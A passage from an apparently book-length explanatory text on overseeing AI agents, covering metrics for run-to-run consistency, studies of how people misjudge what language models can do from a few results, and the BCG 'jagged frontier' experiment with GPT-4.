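| Fare rules before flight search | 1.00 | 0.60 |
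| No identity check | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The harmless swap gets a lower order score than the skipped security check because swapping two steps counts as two edits, while deleting a step counts as one. The scores treat every action as equally important. An overseer who cares about a particular step should measure it separately, for instance by the share of runs in which the identity check came before the change.

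Resource consistency measures how much the cost varies. For each kind of resource $r$, such as time, money or calls to the model, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, and average the results over the resources:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

The score is 0.82 if the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, and 0.37 if the two are equal. It includes only successful runs, so that runs that fail early aren't mistaken for runs that needed few resources.

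### What a handful of runs can't show

All of these measures can mislead when the runs are few, and they err in a flattering direction. Take an agent that succeeds on exactly half its attempts. Its outcome consistency should be 0. But five runs can't split evenly, and they sometimes come out four to one or five to nothing, so the average measured score is 0.2. More generally, with $K$ runs of each task, the expected score is

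$$C_{\text{out}} + \frac{1-C_{\text{out}}}{K}$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a true score of 0.64, but its score measured from five runs would average 0.71. Multiplying the measured score by $K$, the number of runs, then subtracting 1 and dividing by $K-1$ removes this bias. For example, a reported 0.6 from five runs becomes 0.5. The correction works for an average over many tasks, but for a single task it can produce a meaningless result, such as a negative score.

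A streak of successes can mislead in the same way. An agent that fails 14% of the time would still complete a task 20 times in a row about one time in twenty, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Twenty successes in a row therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 successes in a row, so an overseer is unlikely to establish by testing alone that a rare and serious error never happens.

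The runs also have to start from the same state. If the agent's first attempt changes a booking, a second attempt on the same database is a different task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) reset their simulated business systems before every attempt and keep the attempts from sharing any records. Their benchmark also has unusually many repeats, with 20 runs on each of 507 tasks.

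### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that agents answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The second was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

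Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but outcome consistency stayed modest for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency with measures of robustness and predictability, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behavior is easier on the airline tasks because the choices are more structured, but they say other differences between the two sets could explain the gap.

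They also checked whether a task's difficulty helps an overseer guess where an agent will be erratic. Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, consistency tended to either improve or worsen steadily as tasks got harder, depending on the model. The results mostly didn't show the pattern one might expect, in which agents always succeed at easy tasks, always fail at hard ones, and vary most on those in between.

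Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways to solve a task. That is plausible for the order of actions, but a small model may score high on outcome consistency because it fails the same tasks every time. An overseer choosing a small model for its consistency should also check its success rate.

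As noted earlier, agents are more consistent in the types of action they take than in the order they take them. This may be because the tools largely fix what an agent has to do, while its plan shifts. The researchers take the finding as a sign of unstable planning. But the airline example shows that some of the variation could be harmless, and the scores don't separate harmless variation from unstable planning.

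Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to exclude random draws. But reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thinking before they answer, don't let users choose the temperature, so six of the 15 models, including the newest ones from Anthropic, ran at their providers' default settings. Their variation may include random draws, so it can't be attributed to server arithmetic alone. For the other models, temperature zero may make agents look steadier than they would be in use, where developers may choose a higher temperature for better results. Each task was also run only five times, so the average outcome scores are probably too high. The 2026 conference version is the better source for comparing figures, because an earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency.

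Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times, which gives a more detailed picture of recent models. Their agents handle simulated requests in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and office support. A run succeeds only if the agent leaves every record in the right state and makes no extra changes. The table shows three of the models. Its last column can be calculated from the other two columns, because the tasks with 20 successes account for a known part of the average.

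| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success, but by 30 points on the share of tasks completed in every run. An overseer who saw only the averages would have thought the two models much more alike than they are. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and had mixed results on about 78%. An overseer who watched it complete one of the tasks with mixed results would have learned little about whether its next attempt would succeed.

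An agent's consistency also depends on the kind of task, and this effect differs between agents. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at analytical tasks in categories labeled "go", "divert" and "stop". Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash was the reverse. On "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got the same task right all three times, and their failures recurred across attempts. An overseer can easily predict such failures, even though they are bad for the user. A single consistency score averaged over all of an agent's work would hide both patterns.

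### Does removing randomness make an agent reliable?

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing chance makes agents more reliable. The agents operated a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, and their tasks came from a benchmark called OSWorld. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

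One study considered three causes of variation between runs: randomness, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from run to run. For each cause, it changed one thing, repeated the same tasks, and counted how many tasks moved from "not always solved" to "always solved" and how many moved the other way. This comparison can show that a change helps on some tasks and hurts on others, even when the average hardly moves.

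To test the effect of randomness, the researchers ran three open models at temperature zero with calculations that don't depend on batch size, which removes both sources of variation inside the model. In another test, they had the agent write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then gave it that plan on every run. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed on all three attempts.

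| Model | Normal settings | Randomness removed | Randomness removed, same plan every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Removing the randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen3-VL. OpenCUA had a net gain of 20 tasks, and Qwen3-VL had a net loss of 20. Fixing the plan reversed most of Qwen3-VL's loss and most of UI-TARS's gain, but gave OpenCUA little further improvement.

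The agents still didn't behave the same way every time. With randomness removed, OpenCUA completed 25.9% of its attempts but only 18.0% of tasks on all three attempts. If its runs had been identical, those figures would have been equal. The model's calculations were now repeatable, so the remaining variation presumably came from the computer it was operating. In another test, cosmetic changes to the desktop that had no bearing on the tasks lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed on all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop too small to be statistically clear, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

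Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that randomness may help an agent adapt to small variations, so removing it can make failures more likely. The results for two of the three models don't fit this conclusion well. Perhaps an agent without randomness always takes its most probable course of action on a task, and whether this helps depends on how often that course is a good one for the particular model. Results from three fairly small models aren't enough to settle the question.

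Ambiguous instructions and planning also affected how consistently agents succeeded. When the researchers stated in the instructions what counted as success, GPT-5, Claude and Kimi each had more tasks that they completed on every attempt. Guiding agents with lessons from earlier runs helped some models but not others.

A repeatable agent would still be useful to an overseer, because she could replay a run that went wrong and look for the cause. But an exact replay requires the same instruction, files and screen, which rarely recur in real work. Repeatability alone would not let her predict what the agent will do with a new request.

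### Two objections to measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring consistency will remain useful as agents become more capable. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, which leaves nothing to forecast about its success. But they say that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

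The objection may well come true for a fixed set of tasks, and may already have done so for agents that only do simple work. On other work, even an agent with a high success rate can leave many failures to find. An agent that handles 500 bookings a day and succeeds on 99.9% of them will fail about once every two days. If the failures are all of one kind, such as group bookings with an infant, the airline can send those bookings to a person. If they could happen anywhere, someone has to check about 1,000 bookings for every error they find, or the airline has to accept the errors. A more capable agent fails less often, but the consistency of its failures determines how many bookings the airline must check to find them. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 suggest that consistency can differ a great deal between models with fairly similar average success rates.

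Another objection is that people sometimes want variety. Someone using an agent to brainstorm product names would be annoyed to get the same ten every time. Agents that try different routes may also get past obstacles that would stop an agent with a rigid plan. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users weight the measures to suit their purposes or drop any that conflict with those purposes.

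Variation between runs is most clearly useful when an agent can retry a task. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate was 52% with one attempt and 89% when one success in twenty attempts was enough. But retrying helps a user only if she can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed attempts did no harm, and neither is safe to assume when agents change things. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, so there was no error message to trigger a retry. A failed attempt at rebooking a flight may also leave behind a charge or a canceled seat, which the next attempt has to deal with.

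Variety therefore does the least harm in drafts, searches and suggestions, where a person picks the result before it takes effect. For the airline's agent, a supervisor could let the wording of replies and the order of flight searches vary, and measure only whether the identity check comes first on every run and whether the charge is right.

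## How people infer what an AI can do, and where they go wrong

An overseer can repeat only a few tasks often enough to measure how well the agent does them, so she has to infer how it will do on the rest. The airline's supervisor watches the agent rebook a family of four around a canceled connection and concludes that it can certainly correct a misspelled name on a ticket, though she has never seen it do so. She assumes that success on one task means success on another, as she would with a new employee.

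### Why this works for people

The method works well with employees because a person's skills go together. Someone who can do calculus can add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, set out the reasoning with a model borrowed from student testing. Each person has one level of ability in a subject, and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

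Suppose half the applicants for a bookkeeping job are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants complete 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. Weak applicants complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. A manager who sees a single result can calculate what to expect next:

| What the manager sees | Chance the applicant is strong | Chance of success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
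| Success on an easy task | 60% | 44% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy task | 20% | 28% |

The calculation assumes that whoever is better at hard tasks is also better at easy ones. That isn't quite true even of people, who may be good at different things, but it is close enough to be useful.

A person who can define a metaphor can usually spot one in a text, but success on one task is a less reliable sign of related skills in a language model. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), models frequently pass one test of a concept and fail another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. Skill may not carry over even within one subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds that models' performance varies widely across prediction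 tasks drawn from the same dataset, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes such errors as local and opaque, and cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

### What people conclude from one answer

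Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these inferences about language models. They use the term "human generalization function" for the way a person who has seen a model answer one question judges whether it would answer another correctly. Each judgment in their survey had three steps:

1. The participant read a question, $x$, and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. Call this belief $b(x)$.
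2. The participant saw how the model had answered a different question, $x'$.
3. The participant estimated the chance for $x$ again, giving a new belief, $b(x \mid x')$.

The change in belief is the second estimate minus the first:

$$\Delta(x \mid x') = b(x \mid x') - b(x)$$

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, covering areas including academic subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. Each participant gave 15 judgments, so well over a thousand people took part. The survey did not name any particular model.

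In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and drew most of the next stage's questions from the pairs it ranked highest. As a result, the final collection contains far more changed estimates than random pairs would produce.

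BERT could predict these changes in people's expectations fairly well. On 492 pairs held back for testing, it scored 0.81 on discrimination, compared with 0.60 for a forecast that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly. So people's inferences follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a TV sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic.

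Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high because of BERT's training data, but the difference matches a pattern in the survey data. One of BERT's predictions closely resembles the bookkeeping table. People don't revise their expectations for a difficult chemistry question after a model answers a basic question about colors correctly, but they probably do if it gets the basic question wrong.

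Some of these inferences were wrong. Participants saw that Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, had correctly tracked which players swapped positions in a soccer match, and became more confident that it could answer an almost identically worded question. The model answered that question incorrectly. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly, but then failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong, when one had stabbed someone and the other had taken away a child's games.

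A smaller survey compared people's judgments of models with their judgments of other people, using questions on high school chemistry and logical deduction. Participants didn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model. The more confident they were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. For models, the link between confidence and success was much less clear. The human answers came from only 15 people, so the survey modestly supports the idea that the method suits people better than models.

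### How a better model can do worse

A wrong inference matters when it determines which work a model gets. Companies usually compare models on a fixed set of questions, and on a fixed set a model that answers more questions correctly always wins. Vafa and colleagues point out that in practice people choose the questions, and that their choice depends on what they believe about the model. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the work given to model $f$ that consists of question $x$, and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, then

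$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

A more capable model raises $t$ on some questions. It can also change $h$, because people impressed by it give it different work.

The researchers illustrate this with two models that can both do all arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user who tries A correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic and uses it only for that. A user who tries B sees it solve multivariable calculus and reasonably concludes that it can do all math.

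Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A's user understands its limits and gives it only 100 questions, all of which it answers correctly. B gets 300 and answers 200 correctly, a success rate of 67%. A therefore has the better record, although it is the weaker model.

A stronger model can score lower than a weaker one when people choose the questions, as long as the stronger model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. A user could ask the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the stronger model would score 0 and the weaker one 1. This proof doesn't show how often better models do worse, since no real user chooses questions this way.

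Even in the calculus example, B's user isn't clearly worse off. She gets 100 more correct answers than A's user, along with 100 wrong ones. If she can't tell which are wrong, whether she is worse off overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one.

### GPT-4 at low and high stakes

Vafa and colleagues account for the harm from wrong answers in their test of real models. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth $-\alpha$. Someone who believes the model has a chance $b$ of being right should use it when $b > \alpha(1-b)$, or $b > \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a right one, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99%.

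They then scored how well people's beliefs fit what eight models could do. Let $y$ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum \left[\,y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{\sum \left[\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,\right]}$$

A score of 1 would mean that people were certain of success whenever the model was right and certain of failure whenever it was wrong. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

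| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, while Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, did the reverse. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence. This is probably because GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, and each correct answer makes people more confident about other questions, including the ones it will get wrong.

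The gap at 99% is small, though. At that setting almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 both mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The scores are estimates from 500 sampled pairs of questions, reported without margins of error, so the difference of 0.013 may be noise. Under another scoring method, GPT-4 was still the best model at 95% and fell to last place only at 99%.

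The beliefs in this test are also estimates, because nobody asked people about these 500 pairs. When BERT predicted that a person would not change their mind, the researchers kept the person's first estimate. Otherwise, they adjusted it using average beliefs after right and wrong answers. Errors in this method could easily be as large as the gap at 99%.

GPT-4's lead at 50% is much larger, but part of it may have little to do with good inference. People tend to expect success, so they look more accurate when judging a model that usually succeeds. Someone who gave every question a 60% chance of success without reading it would also score higher with GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

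### Judging by human difficulty

Vafa and colleagues show that people's inferences follow a pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux tested one explanation, that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, which they call "human projection". "Judging by human difficulty" is a clearer name, because "projection" also means anticipating what a system will do next.

For their test, they needed tasks whose difficulty for people would not predict whether an AI could do them. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from an international math test for schoolchildren, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for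 people explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT solved it.

Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's results and were paid for accuracy. Each person solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their average estimate was 80%, very close to the truth. But they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the problems easiest for humans and about 65% on the hardest, when its real success rate hardly changed with difficulty. An overseer who checked only the answers to problems that humans find hard would therefore find about as many errors as one who chose answers at random.

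Popowski and colleagues found that when people try to predict an algorithm, they look for a single, familiar idea to explain it. How hard a task is for humans is one such idea, but the AI system does not behave according to it.

Another 222 people predicted the results of a randomly chosen person instead. Their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT did. That could mean that people only partly judge AI by human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as a mixture,

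$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

where $\delta^{H}$ is the task's difficulty for humans, $\delta^{A}$ is its difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the person judges by human difficulty, from 0 to 1. But people may also simply assume that ChatGPT is better at math than the average person. When the researchers looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person, the estimates fell with difficulty about as steeply as they did for ChatGPT. People seem to picture ChatGPT as a person who is good at math.

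Participants next saw one of ChatGPT's results, on either a very easy or a very hard problem, and revised their estimate for a different hard problem. In the study's regression, a success on a very hard problem raised the estimate about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one. Both effects match the direction in the bookkeeping table. The difficulty of the observed problem should have made no difference for a system that fails a fifth of the problems at every level.

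### Sixty rounds of feedback

People who misjudge an AI from one result might correct themselves after seeing more, but Dreyfuss and Raux argue that someone who judges it entirely by how hard tasks are for humans won't, because she can only conclude that the AI is more able than people or less able. She will then give it all of the work or none of it.

The next experiment used two pools of math problems, one easy and one hard. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both, while people succeeded 78% of the time on the easy pool and 23% on the hard one. The best policy is therefore to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people.

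Someone who believes the AI has a single level of ability would expect it to do better on easy problems than on hard ones, even though it solved 66% of both. Under the logistic curve that testing organizations commonly use, the ability that best fits this record implies about 90% success on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both figures are higher than the human rates, so she would give every problem to the AI and attribute its disappointing results on the easy ones to bad luck.

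Participants went through 60 problems, 30 from each pool. For each one they chose either a random person or the AI, saw whether their choice had succeeded, and earned a small bonus if it had. At the end they made one decision with more money at stake, choosing who would solve ten problems from each pool.

The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. They showed 59 people an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and displayed its sample answers with a typewriter effect. Another 58 people saw the same AI described in impersonal language as a black box.

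| | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI both pools | 34% | 15% |
| Made the best choice | 55% | 73% |

After 60 rounds, a third of the people who worked with the humanlike version still gave the AI problems that people solved better. Describing the AI as a black box cut that share by more than half. This description also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which could by itself lead them to hand over fewer problems, but the difference remained about as large after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations. By the end, people who had worked with the black box no longer assumed that an AI that did well on one pool of problems would do well on the other.

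These percentages come from a second, small sample. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no rise in the share who made the best choice. The researchers concluded that many participants had misjudged which pool was harder for people, so they labeled the pools "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. They had also picked the success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible. Participants also had little reason to work hard to spot the difference, since over the final 20 problems the best choice would produce about 14.4 successes on average and giving everything to the AI about 13.2.

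An airline could still try the idea at almost no cost by calling its agent "the booking system" and removing "I" from its status reports.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People judge AI not only by how hard a task is for humans, but also by how easily a person could have made the same mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have already checked, so its mistakes are good answers to the wrong question. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

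The researchers collected pairs of real mistakes like these. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two mistakes. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the unreasonable ones.

Participants' estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell after both reasonable and unreasonable mistakes, but the drop was 80% larger after unreasonable ones. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to a library of parenting articles, 39% chose Dewey after unreasonable mistakes and 49% after reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. This difference points the same way but is fragile, because it comes from about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other.

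A person who recommended baby food to someone asking about car seats would seem seriously confused. Dewey did so because its matching went wrong, as it did for the other mistake. Dewey's answers are mostly useful, so Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that the parents read too much into the odd ones. Absurd mistakes even have an advantage for an overseer, because they are easier to notice than a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

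People may also ignore an AI's recommendations for a while after it makes an obvious mistake. In an experiment described in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. Sometimes the AI contradicted a participant who was almost certain, and the participant barely changed their estimate. These participants changed their estimate on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. However, such events were concentrated among people who rarely changed their estimates anyway, and the evidence was mixed after controlling for this.

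### An experiment that found no extra penalty

If people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, an AI's failures on easy tasks should reduce their reliance on it more than its failures on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) registered this prediction before collecting data from 577 American adults for *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

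Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to branching diagrams with seven. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for each chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it produced the right one. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so a higher bid indicates more confidence in the tool.

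Bids fell as the number of errors rose, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, with bids averaging $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones.

This is only weak evidence that there is no effect. The difference before rounding was about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so the true penalty for easy errors could be around three cents, as much as the cost of two additional errors. Easy errors also lowered participants' ratings significantly more than hard ones did on general survey questions about how useful they expect AI to be, such as whether it increases their productivity.

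### What could reconcile the results

Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a pattern of errors fits what users expected and how clearly they can see it. Calculators are nothing like people, but people rely on them because they know what calculators can do. In the diagram experiment, the errors were all in the simplest diagrams or all in the most complex ones, and both patterns are easy to spot. ChatGPT's math errors had no pattern that people could have learned to use instead of human difficulty. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They propose testing it with errors that are harder to notice, such as ones that depend on unusual characters in the labels.

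Another, simpler explanation follows from the design. All the participants with a given number of errors saw the same ten diagrams, so those who saw failures on easy diagrams also saw successes on hard ones. In the bookkeeping example, an applicant who fails an easy task and completes a hard one has a 43% chance of being strong, the same as an applicant who completes the easy task and fails the hard one. With the logistic curve, the two surprises cancel exactly for any set of tasks, because only the total number of successes matters. People who judged entirely by human difficulty could therefore have bid the same amount in both groups. Dreyfuss and Raux's designs avoid this problem, because participants saw either a single result or the same three successes followed by different mistakes.

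Bids may also be too insensitive to show small effects. The tool's success rate was 90% in the group with one error and 50% in the group with five. A person who only cared about the expected reward would have bid 20 cents less in the second group, but actual bids were only 6 cents lower. If people reacted so little to how often the tool failed, a reaction to which diagrams it failed on would be hard to detect. Participants had also just seen a summary that gave the percentage of errors, which may have drawn their attention to the total number of errors.

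People may be getting used to AI as well. In the diagram experiment, those who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while people who follow the subject did not. This finding is exploratory and needs confirming. It would fit Vafa and colleagues' warning that people could generalize differently as they learn more about language models.

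An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same successes and varying only the difficulty of the failures. If easy failures still lower people's estimates of the AI's ability no more than hard ones do, people have probably stopped judging by what humans find difficult, at least for tools like this one.

### How much carries over to newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 are several generations old. Overseers today should not expect an agent to fail a fifth of all school math problems, and if a model solves all of them, they don't have to predict which ones it will fail. Dreyfuss and Raux said that their figures were not meant to describe the best models. They argued that what is hard for AI still differs from what is hard for people, citing tests in which AI agents struggled with tasks that people find simple, but those tests date from 2023 and 2024.

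No one seems to have published a repeat of either study with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which tests whether people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one kind of task to another. It uses a simulated AI that is right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed these rates because the accuracy of real systems fluctuates too much for a controlled comparison. This makes it easier to study people's beliefs, but it doesn't show how well their guesses would match a current model.

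People's habits of judging AI may outlast the models that revealed them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps them on simple tasks. The study concerns time and effort saved rather than whether the answers are right, but the error resembles the overconfidence about easy math problems.

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call the habit a bias, because someone who knows little about an AI needs a starting point, and learning about each task separately is slow. The habit will serve an overseer well if the agent fails more often as tasks get harder for people, and will mislead her otherwise. Which of these is true can differ between agents and between kinds of work.

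An airline supervisor who oversees an AI booking agent can use her own records to test whether the agent fails more often on bookings that a new employee would find hard. She takes a sample of finished bookings and, before looking at the results, marks each one as easy or hard by that standard. Then she compares how often the agent failed in each group. If it failed about as often on the easy bookings as on the hard ones, she should stop using difficulty to decide which bookings to check.

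## Finding which tasks the agent can do by testing it

The airline's supervisor can find out what her agent can do by giving it a sample of each kind of work and checking the results. This takes more effort than sizing up a new employee, but she has to do it because the agent's capability is jagged, so she can't tell from how hard a booking looks whether the agent will get it right.

### Why a language model's skills are uneven

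A language model first learns by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of what AI systems can and can't do, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and that language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. A model may therefore have trained on many explanations of a customs rule that most people never read about.

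What the model learns depends on what people write down. Textbooks explain calculus at length, but hardly anyone writes that a suitcase left in a taxi is no longer at the hotel, because every reader knows it. The model also receives text as tokens rather than letters. It may get the word "strawberry" in two or three pieces. A child can count the r's by looking, but the model must have learned how each piece is spelled.

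Developers then train the model further by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in math and coding. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who argues that models' skill "spikes" around such tasks. For example, a program can check whether an airline's agent charged the right fare difference, but it can't easily check whether the agent understood a traveler who asked for "the usual, but earlier".

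These causes explain why gaps exist, but they are too general to show where a particular model's gaps are. Karpathy's point is also a practitioner's explanation rather than a measured result.

### Consultants who couldn't tell the tasks apart

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They issued a working paper that September, and the journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026. The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023.

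Each consultant did a warm-up task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short course of videos and documents on how to use it. About half the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe, a project of 18 tasks that ranged from thinking up ideas to writing a press release. The others got a business case about a clothing company with three brands and had to recommend which one the chief executive should invest in.

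The researchers had tested both assignments beforehand and adjusted them so that GPT-4 would do well on the shoe project and fail the brand case without careful guidance. The brand case came with a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the accompanying notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the conclusion.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
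| Shoe project: average grade (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: rating for coherent argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, the consultants with GPT-4 did better work in less time. On the brand case they also finished sooner, but they were wrong 19 percentage points more often on average. The course may have made this worse, although the difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without it is only borderline significant. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the errors to consultants who trusted GPT-4's reading of the numbers over the evidence in the interviews.

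Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even among the recommendations that were wrong. A manager who judged the recommendations by how persuasive they were would have preferred those from the group that was right least often.

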